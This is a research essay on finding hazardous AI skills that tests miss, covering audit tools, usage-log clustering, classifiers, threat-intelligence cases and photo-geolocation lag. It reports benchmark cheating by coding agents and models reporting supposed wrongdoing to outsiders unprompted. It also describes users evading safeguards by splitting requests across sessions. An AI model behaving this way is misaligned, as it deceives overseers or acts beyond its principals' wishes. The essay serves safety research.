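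Participants in an online survey then judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid, which suggests that about 100 of the 1,330 did not properly test the ability they described. The participants also marked the answers, and the automatic judge's scores agreed with theirs fairly well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of correct answers that it passed, was 0.86 out of 1. The judge passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, so the archive probably credits GPT-4o with some abilities it lacks. Agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks, where the participants may also have been wrong, since they weren't experts.

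About one proposal in five was still new when the search stopped, so it was far from finished. It also covered only single text exchanges without tools, so it could not have found that a model can research strangers on the web or keep up a deception for a week. The models were from 2024, and newer ones could write harder tasks and test agents over many steps, which Lu and colleagues suggest as an extension.

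A more basic limit is that the scientist looked for interesting tasks, not dangerous ones. Lu and colleagues say that the method could reveal a new way around a model's safeguards, but the examples they discuss are puzzles, ciphers and invented languages. The novelty filter might even discard a hazardous skill. For example, it might reject the task of guessing a writer's home town from a forum post, because that looks much like ordinary reading comprehension and the archive would soon be full of reading tasks.

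### Behavior and ability

Several tools automate the search for bad behavior rather than for hazardous skills. Behavior is what a model tends to do, while skill is what it could do if it tried. A model could be excellent at finding a stranger's address and still behave perfectly in every test because nobody asked it to find one. It could also behave badly without any unusual skill.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, looks for bad behavior in AI models. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation or type of conduct to explore, such as a model deceiving a user to reach its goal. An auditor model then invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates any tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores each conversation on several scales, and people read the most worrying ones.

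Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 such instructions. Some models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders when a scenario gave them broad freedom to act inside an invented organization. A few did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic concluded that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than a consistent wish to prevent harm.

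Anthropic also acknowledges that 111 scenarios are too few to cover many unusual cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was difficult to compare with other models because it often speculated that it was in a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic to reduce this problem. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can also depend on the context researchers give the auditor.

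Once Petri has found a behavior, a companion tool called Bloom can estimate how common it is. Bloom writes many scenarios around one behavior and scores the model in each (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested it on ten versions of Claude that had secret instructions to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, but the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

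The research group Transluce searches for prompts that trigger a behavior. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained models to write prompts that bring out a behavior chosen in advance. Later, in *WeirdChat* (2026), Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues searched six openly available models for broad types of trouble, such as harm to the user or false statements by a model about its own actions. They collected more than 1,300 patterns of behavior and published over 175,000 conversations. Some patterns were dangerous to users, and others were merely strange, such as a model replying in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Some patterns appeared in only 1% of replies to the same prompt.

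These tools can't easily be turned into a search for unknown skills. A researcher could instruct Petri to test whether a model will trace someone, but then the skill is already on the researcher's list. Like Anthropic's surveillance test, the judge would measure the model's willingness rather than its skill.

This work does suggest a way to measure how well a search finds hidden skills. Anthropic's *AuditBench* is a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Because the researchers know which behavior each model has, they can count how often an investigating AI agent misses it. They gave the agent 13 sets of tools, and the most effective set used another model to write varied prompts. Other tools produced accurate evidence that did not help, because the agent ignored it or failed to draw the right conclusion. A developer could likewise train a model in some obscure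 skill, hide this from the testing team and see whether the team finds it. Repeating the exercise with many skills would show what share the search misses.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

A tester can also run an older and a newer model on the same tasks and look for anything only the newer one does. This needs no list of harms, and the Code already requires developers to report how a model's abilities differ from those of their other models on the market.

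Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool for this kind of comparison. It divides the work of AI agents into single actions, such as running one command. A model summarizes each action without the details of the particular task, and software places the summaries on a map where similar actions lie close together. For each point p on the map, the tool calculates

Δ(p) = f(p) − average of the other groups' f(p)

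where f(p) is the density of one group's actions around that point. A group can be one model or one type of task. Human reviewers start with the regions where Δ is highest and decide for themselves whether the actions are a problem.

The tool found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the test's designers have removed from a software project. The map showed an unusual cluster of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the project's stored history and copied the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12 points each. The reviewers needed less than ten minutes and looked at no more than 12 actions.

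Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions, on average, a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. Two of the three tests contained loopholes that other people had already found.

| Test | Hodoscope | Same tool without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

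Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. But a version that ignored the other groups did almost as well on two of the three tests, so comparing groups clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly. Zhong and colleagues compared several models at once or one model on two kinds of task, so the results don't directly show how well the tool would work when comparing a new model with only its predecessor.

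Comparing two models can also miss a hazard they share. A tester looking only for differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in attribute inference would have found little, although both could already expose people's personal details.

Developers can also compare models using an archive of invented tasks. Lu and colleagues gave the 1,330 tasks from GPT-4o to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, to see where it fell behind. A developer could instead look for skills a new model has gained by saving the tasks its old model failed and giving them to the new one. A reviewer would then read only the tasks the new model solves.

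The judge's errors would create some false gains. Suppose that it scores 5% of answers wrongly, at random. Even if the new model is no better than the old one, the number of tasks that appear to change from failure to success is about

0.05 × 0.95 × 1,330 = 63

Running each task several times would remove most of these, but not the ones where the judge misunderstands the task and makes the same mistake every time.

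### False alarms

Rare hazards cause the same trouble as rare attributes, because even an accurate judge will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a developer runs a million automated sessions, of which 10 reveal a real hazard. The judge catches all 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The total number of flags is

10 + 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,010

so only about 1% of them are real. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 84 hours to read them all and would see some 100 false alarms for every real case. The judge is still very useful, because reading all million sessions would take more than 83,000 hours. But someone who has just dismissed 99 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

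An error rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 conversations, and the best had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good for ranking conversations, but 40 examples are too few to establish a very low error rate. Even if a judge made no mistakes on 40 harmless conversations, its error rate could still be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three, which would mean about 75,000 false alarms in a million sessions. To support a figure of 0.1%, people would have to check a judge's verdicts on about 3,000 harmless conversations and find no mistakes.

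Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated search often exploits gaps in a judge's instructions, especially when the behavior is hard to bring out. Their first judge for self-harm, for example, counted some harmless advice as dangerous. A judge's error rate on ordinary conversations therefore understates its error rate on conversations that a program has optimized to get flagged. The researchers labeled examples by hand and had a model revise the judge's instructions until the judge's decisions consistently matched their labels.

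A second judge can shorten the list. If it removes 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real cases, about 50 false alarms and 9 real cases remain, and the share of real cases rises from 1% to about 15%. The gain would be much smaller if both judges came from similar models, because they might misjudge the same conversations.

Reviewers can save more time by grouping similar flags. If the 1,000 false alarms come from 30 misunderstandings, they can read a few examples of each, although they might miss a lone real case in a large group. The most convincing way to check an ability is to compare the answer with the truth. A detailed profile of a stranger may impress a judge, but a test on volunteers or invented people would show whether the details were right.

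### Outside researchers

Outside researchers can test what a developer's staff and models would not think of, but they need access and protection from lawsuits. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, break EU law on users' confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

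Under the Code, a developer also can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk.

This protection covers evaluators whom the developer has selected. It doesn't cover a hobbyist who breaks a company's usage rules while investigating a strange result, or a user who finds a hazardous skill by accident, so the people most likely to try something unusual may have the least protection. The developer also doesn't have to provide this access for a risk where the model counts as similarly safe to an older one.

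The Code suggests anonymous reporting channels and bounties, which are payments for reporting a problem, as ways to learn about a model after its release. Bounties work best when the company can say in advance what it will pay for. Anthropic pays people who report ways around its classifiers, and it can check a report by repeating the attack. A company that offered money for any unlisted hazardous skill would receive many weak reports, and for each one it would have to decide whether the skill was hazardous and whether the model was better at it than a search engine. The staged review that Campos and colleagues propose for red teaming could help by giving every report a quick check and developing a threat model only for the few that pass.

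Deciding who should receive a report is also harder for a skill than for a software flaw. Zhong and colleagues reported the Commit0 loophole to the benchmark's maintainers, who could fix it for every model at once. But if someone discovers that one company's model can profile tenants for a landlord, other companies' models can probably do it too. A useful reporting system would therefore pass such discoveries to every developer with a comparable model.

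### The generator's imagination

One objection to automated discovery is that it can only find tasks that its generator thinks of. Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced much the same tasks. They rightly present this as a sign that the method is stable, but it means that another run adds little. The runs are also far from independent, so a capture-and-recapture estimate of the total number of tasks based on them would be much too low.

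Changing the generator makes a large difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the archive grew to 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, more than twice as many as before. More of the new tasks mixed subjects in unusual ways, such as biology inspired by quantum physics. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect in Bloom. GPT-5 wrote largely neutral political questions, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned toward the Democrats. When different models played the user, GPT-5 barely brought out a planted quirk that the others brought out clearly.

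Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists. This costs little and clearly helps, but models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text and may share blind spots. Testers could add variety by starting from court records, complaints to consumer agencies or a list of occupations. A search with 20 tasks for each of 500 occupations would have 10,000 tasks and cost about $1,000 at the price Lu and colleagues report. Many of the tasks would be dull, but they would include the work of bailiffs, letting agents and debt collectors, which a model asked for something interesting might never choose.

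Some evidence suggests that a generator can find failures that its training data doesn't describe. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to test Llama 3 8B, which Meta released after GPT-4o's training data ended, and GPT-4o found many failures. But these failures came from familiar kinds of task, such as rotating a grid of numbers.

### Recognizing a harmful use

A search can also turn up a hazardous skill without anyone noticing. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a coding agent looking up the correct answer in a project's history, the model rated the action as a routine step. It identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing this form of cheating. A judge that isn't told what to look for may also miss the hazard when a model works out where somebody lives, since the answer is accurate, polite and responsive to the question.

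Hodoscope leaves the decision to people for this reason, but people have the same difficulty. Most reviewers would see guessing the location of a holiday photograph as a clever game, while someone who works at a domestic violence shelter would see the danger at once. Choosing reviewers from different occupations may therefore matter as much as choosing varied tasks.

A person has to recognize each kind of hazard only once. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of cheating they had found to the judges' instructions, the weaker judges improved by up to 6.5 percentage points on a standard measure of how well they separated cheating from honest work. Testers could also change the question to who might be hurt if a stranger made the same request, since a more direct question helped models catch phishing emails in Heiding and colleagues' tests.

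### Publishing a discovery

Publishing a hazardous skill can teach it to people who would not have found it themselves. Researchers who find a software flaw can wait to publish until somebody has fixed it, as Zhong and colleagues did with Commit0. A developer can't remove a skill such as careful reading from a model as cleanly. In 30 business days, it could train the model to refuse some requests, add a classifier or warn the people most at risk. None of this would help with a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't change the copies people already have.

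Researchers can report that a skill exists, how accurate it is and what it costs without publishing the prompts and software, as they did in the main phishing trials. Developers may dispute results they can't reproduce, but privately sharing the full method with them and a few independent evaluators would solve much of that problem.

Chowdhury and colleagues published their prompts and conversations in full. That choice is easier to defend because most of the behaviors they looked for would harm the user. A stranger gains little from knowing how to make a chatbot give its user bad advice, while a company that builds products on these models can use the published material to test them.

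Secrecy can also harm people, because they can't protect themselves from a skill they have never heard of. If a warning would let them protect themselves, for example by deleting a few revealing posts, early publication probably helps them more than it helps offenders, who could discover the skill by asking a chatbot an ordinary question. Delaying publication longer is easier to justify when the method is hard to find and potential victims can do nothing about it.

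## Finding hazardous skills in records of real use

After releasing a model, a developer that keeps its users' conversations can search them for uses that its testers missed. Staff cannot read millions of conversations, and most users would not want them to, so developers have models do most of the reading.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this. Clio starts with a sample of conversations and has no list of harms to look for. It works in five steps:

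1. A model summarizes what the user wanted in each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A stronger model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without personal details.
4. The model arranges the groups in levels, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones.
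5. Analysts explore the groups on a map and look further into any that they did not expect.

Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations covering 20 ordinary subjects in 15 languages. It matched 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar number of conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think part of the drop came from the model's reluctance to discuss these subjects, which affected the sorting and made the invented conversations worse.

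They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate. The usual mistake was to leave out some of the requests in a long conversation on several topics, though the model tended to keep the more harmful ones. That helps when the model recognizes the harm, but a request to work out where a photograph was taken looks innocent, so a summary could easily omit it.

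These tests had almost 1,000 conversations per subject on average, so they mainly measure how well Clio sorts common subjects. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, however serious. If an off-list skill appeared in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a run on a million conversations would contain about ten examples. The researchers' cost estimate assumes groups of about 100, so those ten would probably be placed in a larger group with a harmless title. The skill would have to appear about ten times as often to fill a group of that size.

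A developer can improve its chances of finding a hazardous skill by filtering the conversations first. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, it ran Clio only on conversations in which the model had done so. To look for skills that threaten privacy, a developer could select conversations about a particular private person. If these made up 1% of 100 million conversations and included every use of the skill, filtering would leave a million conversations, with about 1,000 examples among them. It would cost about $45,000 at the price that Tamkin and colleagues give for summaries. The developer would still have to guess that conversations about private people were worth examining, but that guess is much less specific than naming the skill.

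Even a large group can go unnoticed if its title sounds harmless. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reproduces instructions for naming groups in this kind of system. They tell the model to describe harmful subjects specifically but to assume neither good nor bad faith. Requests from stalkers and holidaymakers could therefore end up together under a title such as "Identify where photographs were taken".

### Misuse that Clio found

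Clio's clearest successes involved many accounts doing the same thing. In one case, users in a large group of conversations asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam network, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated instructions to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to its model.

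Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections. Most of the activity it then removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned. Tamkin and colleagues report no hazardous skill that was new to them. Their cases are evidence that grouping conversations reveals unusual patterns of use, which is a necessary step toward finding such a skill.

The same method could expose a fraud in which each conversation looks harmless. In the dating-app operation, Anthropic found that no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money. Thousands of personas with similar instructions would be easier to notice as a group.

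### Classifiers for known harms

A classifier is a program trained on examples to recognize one kind of content. It can check every conversation as it happens and block a reply, which Clio cannot do. But it learns to recognize only the harms its developer has chosen.

Biology, a listed domain, has some of the most developed classifiers, and Anthropic's cases from 2026 show the limits of their coverage. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Because the classifiers on stronger models block such work, all of it took place on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited help. Two other researchers used Claude in projects on venoms and toxins that could yield either medicines or poisons, and the classifier barely interfered. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these were experts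 working on new compounds. Anthropic does not claim that any of these researchers intended harm.

Clio can help a developer find mistakes in its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details, as attempts to track someone often are.

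All of the misses involved content that Anthropic's rules already covered. For an off-list skill, the model's rating and the classifier's score could both be low, so comparing them would reveal nothing.

However, grouping can supply the categories for a new classifier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied whether conversations with Claude weaken people's control over their own lives. The researchers had a model summarize conversations that users had rated, grouped the summaries, and used the groups along with their own reasoning to define what to look for. Automated screening of about 1.5 million interactions from December 2025 then selected 7.35% for closer analysis. The researchers chose the theme in advance, so they were searching within a known area of concern, but the same steps would work for other themes, such as requests about private individuals.

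### How threat-intelligence teams work

Threat-intelligence teams investigate people who misuse a model, often starting from an account. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the account's owner did and, if they can, who the owner is. They then ban the accounts, pass what they learned to the people who build safeguards, and sometimes inform governments or other companies.

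Anthropic's investigations have started from different kinds of leads. A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to an operation producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. In another case, the biology classifier blocked a grant application about making a virus more dangerous, and the investigation uncovered a platform giving researchers covert access to Claude. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

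Investigations that start from a suspicious account can reveal a skill no classifier covers, because investigators read everything the user did. They work much less well for people who give no other cause for suspicion. Nearly all of the surveillance cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involved operators aligned with a state. A landlord who profiles tenants, or a man looking for a former partner, would probably not attract the attention of a threat-intelligence team.

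The findings also improve detection in listed domains. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It found that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest, and that how well they coordinated the AI's work mattered more. Anthropic updated its classifiers accordingly.

### Skills that the published reports reveal

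Most of what OpenAI and Google have published concerns familiar harms. The Google reports focus on hacking, and treat research on people as one stage of an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, describes attackers using AI to speed up reconnaissance, social engineering and malware writing. In May, Google announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. That discovery is significant, but every major developer already tests for hacking skills.

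Anthropic's September report contains better evidence about skills that the tests leave out. One customer, apparently working for a commercial surveillance company, gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with confidence ratings. The customer was using this technique, called attribute inference, to separate supporters of Iran's government from its opponents. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot and found no evidence that anyone had acted on the results.

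In another operation, people working for Chinese government interests profiled Uyghurs in Syria, looking for people who would be easier to recruit because of financial stress or separation from family. The operator did not speak Arabic, and Claude wrote the recruitment messages in the local dialect. Claude refused some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic also describes a Chinese unit that monitored religious groups. The unit had once needed many teams of analysts but had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

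These surveillance cases showed that the skill was good enough for professionals to rely on. The harm was known, since Anthropic's rules already prohibited surveillance without consent. The same report describes people using Claude to develop guided rockets and attack drones, a category of misuse that Anthropic says is new since its previous report. The four risks in the EU Code of Practice do not include conventional weapons. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

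Anthropic also began to measure some of these skills in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which appeared alongside the threat report. In one test, models had to work out, without searching the web, where 6,000 outdoor photographs were taken. In another, they used a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users and a restricted search tool to estimate where each person lived. The errors are medians, so half of the guesses were closer.

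| Model | Photographs, median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Home location from posts, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (downloadable) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about locating street scenes, have a median error of 151 km. This is only a rough comparison because they saw different images and could look around in each scene. On the posts, always guessing New York would give a median error of 727 km. For 135 of the users, or 8%, at least one of the six models tested reliably guessed a location within a kilometer of home. Most of these users had mentioned something like a street or a student residence, and Anthropic thinks 23 of the results were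 lucky guesses.

In a third test, models had to match accounts on different platforms that belonged to the same invented person. Mythos Preview did best, taking about 11 minutes for a typical case of 37,000 words, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic warns that the invented posts were not fully realistic, so it uses the scores to compare models, not to measure real performance.

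These tests make a measurement missing from the system card for Mythos 5.1, which scored only how the model responded to surveillance requests. They also show that once investigators see people using a skill, testers can measure how good the model is at it and check whether other models can do the same.

Even when a company catches an operation, it may see only part of it, because offenders divide their work between models. In February 2025, OpenAI described an apparent surveillance operation whose members seemed to have used, or tried to use, both OpenAI's models and another American company's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) partly avoids this problem by also drawing on Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates break-ins for the victims and so can find evidence of an attack whichever model the attacker used.

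### Incident databases and reporting duties

Public incident databases collect cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news reports and accepts submissions from anyone. These databases can reveal a model's skill at fraud once victims, police or journalists connect a scam with AI. They will usually miss its skill at finding private information, since people seldom learn how a stranger found their address. An entry also doesn't show whether the incident would have happened without AI.

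Laws require developers to report some incidents to governments. Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, large developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Like OpenAI's legal framework, the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

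Using a model to trace a stranger or run an ordinary scam would therefore almost never trigger a report in California. Fraud would count only in an extreme case, such as a model stealing a billion dollars in a single incident without meaningful human supervision.

The EU AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents to the AI Office, and they include serious harm to health or property and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A stalking case that began with a model's inference might qualify on grounds of health or fundamental rights, and a large fraud might qualify as harm to property. Lawyers could argue over whether the model led to the harm, since a person decided to commit the crime.

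Both duties depend on the developer learning of the incident. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, its own employees, and complaints from users, regulators and the press among its sources, and its internal definition of an incident is wider than the law's. OpenAI could therefore record a fraud or privacy case without reporting it to any government. These reports also come after a harm, while a group of unusual conversations might reveal the skill before anyone is seriously harmed.

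### Missing and misleading records

Developers receive no records from models that people run on their own computers, so they have to rely on tests and outside reports to find hazardous skills in them. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the platform. Kimi K3's scores suggest that users of downloadable models already have access to much of the skill involved in locating people.

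Some paying customers also have agreements that the developer will not keep their conversations. These agreements protect hospitals, law firms and other organizations with good reasons for secrecy, but offenders can also use them to avoid detection. The covert biology platform sent its traffic through a service with such an agreement, and passed requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic excludes organizations with these agreements from Clio, so Clio could miss a skill used mainly by such customers. Anthropic now argues that developers need to retain at least some data to offer advanced biology skills safely.

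Many harmful requests look ordinary in usage records. A Russian buyer seeking military goods asked Claude for price inquiries, supplier searches and tender documents, which any purchasing department might need. Other users split up their work on purpose. Claude refused nine of one Iranian user's ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when he divided the work into small pieces over several sessions. Grouping conversations by subject would scatter those pieces among harmless ones about web development. An investigator who follows one account over time has a better chance of seeing the whole project.

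Searching conversations for privacy harms also reduces privacy. Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations for information that could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the conversations contained some, as did about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. A model did the checking, and it had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. *Urania* (2025) notes that systems like Clio give no formal privacy guarantee, and proposes one based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Such a limit necessarily hides uses that only a few people share, which may include the first sign of a new hazard.

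For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's protections, the minimum group size and the final check for private information, and lets a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts. Anthropic has to lift the minimum because it would discard a lone stalker's conversations. These investigations also expose people who are not suspects. A conversation about tracing someone contains details about that person, who never agreed to share them. While investigating Chinese companies that were copying Claude's abilities, Anthropic came across names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who were using other companies' chatbots and did not know their messages had gone to Claude.

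A developer could limit the intrusion by running the protected version on all conversations and allowing staff to look at individual accounts only after a group of similar conversations raises concern. Staff would then not see most users' conversations, but they would also miss an offender whose requests resemble nobody else's.

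## Measuring the time from release to discovery

A developer can search its usage records only after a release, so people may already be using a hazardous skill when the search begins. The discovery lag is the time between the release of the first model with a hazardous skill and the first public report of that skill. The dates of the first private use and the developer's first response help to show the consequences of the lag.

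Even the release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that early access to GPT-4's ability to read pictures began in March 2023, six months before the broad release. Private use rarely leaves a public trace, but the card describes a sample of early testers' requests from July and August 2023. A fifth of the requests asked for general explanations of a picture, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" Some people were therefore asking the model about places before most of the public could use it.

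### Why hazardous skills go unreported

A skill stays hidden if nobody gives the model the right task. In 2023, researchers studying privacy and language models mostly looked for memorized text, so few asked a model to guess facts about a stranger.

People can also see a skill without seeing the hazard, especially when it looks like a game, as locating photographs does.

Sometimes the model has the skill, but ordinary users can't easily apply it because they would first have to collect a stranger's posts or pictures. If a company then adds web search or connects the model to a social network, the skill seems new even though the model may not have changed. A developer that repeats its tests only for new models will miss this, so it should also repeat them when the product changes.

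### Personal facts from posts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Staab and colleagues published their study of attribute inference in October, about seven months later. The developers knew sooner, because the researchers had shared all their data with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publication.

The true lag is probably longer than seven months. Even the smallest version of Llama 2 got about half the facts right, so models released before GPT-4 could probably infer some of them too. Specialized programs had been guessing writers' age and sex for at least ten years, but each needed its own training data, whereas an attacker with a general model didn't have to build anything.

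The lag also depends on what counts as a report. Staab and colleagues note that Bubeck and colleagues had already mentioned the threat in an April 2023 paper, which would make the lag about one month. October is the better date because a warning without a measurement doesn't show that a model has the skill.

### Locating photographs

OpenAI released its o3 model on April 16, 2025. It could crop, rotate and zoom in on a picture while reasoning about it, and users soon found that it was good at working out where photographs were taken. According to TechSpot, they tested it on everything from restaurant menus to selfies. By April 18, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) had reported both the trend and OpenAI's response.

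OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse. It announced no new measures. These safeguards do little against a stalker who already knows whose photograph it is and asks only where the street is. The safety report for o3 did not mention this use, according to Tech Edt's *ChatGPT trend raises privacy concerns with photo-based location searches*, though the article mostly repeats other outlets' reporting.

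Individual users ran more careful tests within two weeks. The programmer Simon Willison described one in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025). He first turned off ChatGPT's memory so that the model could not use details from his earlier conversations. Two days later, Willison (2025) reported that o3 had narrowly beaten Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, in a five-round game. The model made the better guess in only two rounds, but those guesses were close enough for it to win overall. When Patterson added false coordinates to a picture's hidden data, o3 detected that they did not fit the scene.

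These dates give a lag of two days, but o3 was not the first model with the skill. OpenAI had tested its models for it before the broad release of GPT-4's picture-reading version in September 2023. It concluded that the model could usually do no better than name the city, so someone using the model alone was less likely to find a precise location. It was stricter about identifying people in photographs, training the model to refuse more than 98% of those requests. OpenAI had therefore recognized both the skill and the hazard 19 months before the excitement over o3, but judged the skill too weak to matter much.

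In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) later compared 25 models, including several older than o3. The table shows how often five of them placed a photograph within a kilometer of where it was taken, and how often, on average across four sets of pictures, they named the right city.

| Model | Social-media-like photos, within 1 km | Flickr photos, within 1 km | Right city, four sets |
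|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 16.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 19.1% | 36.6% |
| o3 | 37% | 11.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (downloadable) | 36% | 6.9% | 29.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, about 17 months before o3, could already locate many everyday pictures precisely. OpenAI's earlier judgment still holds for the Flickr photos, most of which no model could locate to within a kilometer. The social-media-like pictures were easier because about 85% contained text, such as a sign.

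o3's low score for precise location may say little about its skill. Across the four sets, it apparently gave no usable answer for about a third of the pictures, yet it named the right city more often than any other model. Zero scores are also doubtful. Llama 3.2 90B placed none of the social-media-like pictures within a kilometer but 14.8% of those in one of the Flickr sets, so its zero probably reflects a problem with the test.

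The news site TechCrunch reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. According to TechSpot, TechCrunch found that GPT-4o gave the same answer as o3 more often than not.

Researchers had also written about the skill before o3's release. Grainge and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which general models often matched or beat specialized location programs. *'truesight (stylometry)' directory*, a bibliography by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2023), also lists an early 2025 paper on precise location and a post about GPT-4.5's ability. The two-day lag therefore measures how quickly o3 drew public attention to a skill that specialists already knew about.

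Later studies show that accuracy depends heavily on the pictures and does not always improve with each release. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 300 photographs and found that every model's average error was far larger than its median, because guesses tended to be either very close or very far off. The investigative group Bellingcat tested models on its staff's holiday photographs in June 2025 and again two months later. In the second test, which GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints, GPT-5 did considerably worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high, and Google's AI Mode did best. With only 20 pictures, small differences between models mean little, but GPT-5 sometimes named the wrong country where o4-mini-high had found the street.

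Bellingcat could not repeat the test on o4-mini-high because OpenAI had removed the model from the menu when it released GPT-5. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders may no longer be able to find out whether it had a skill.

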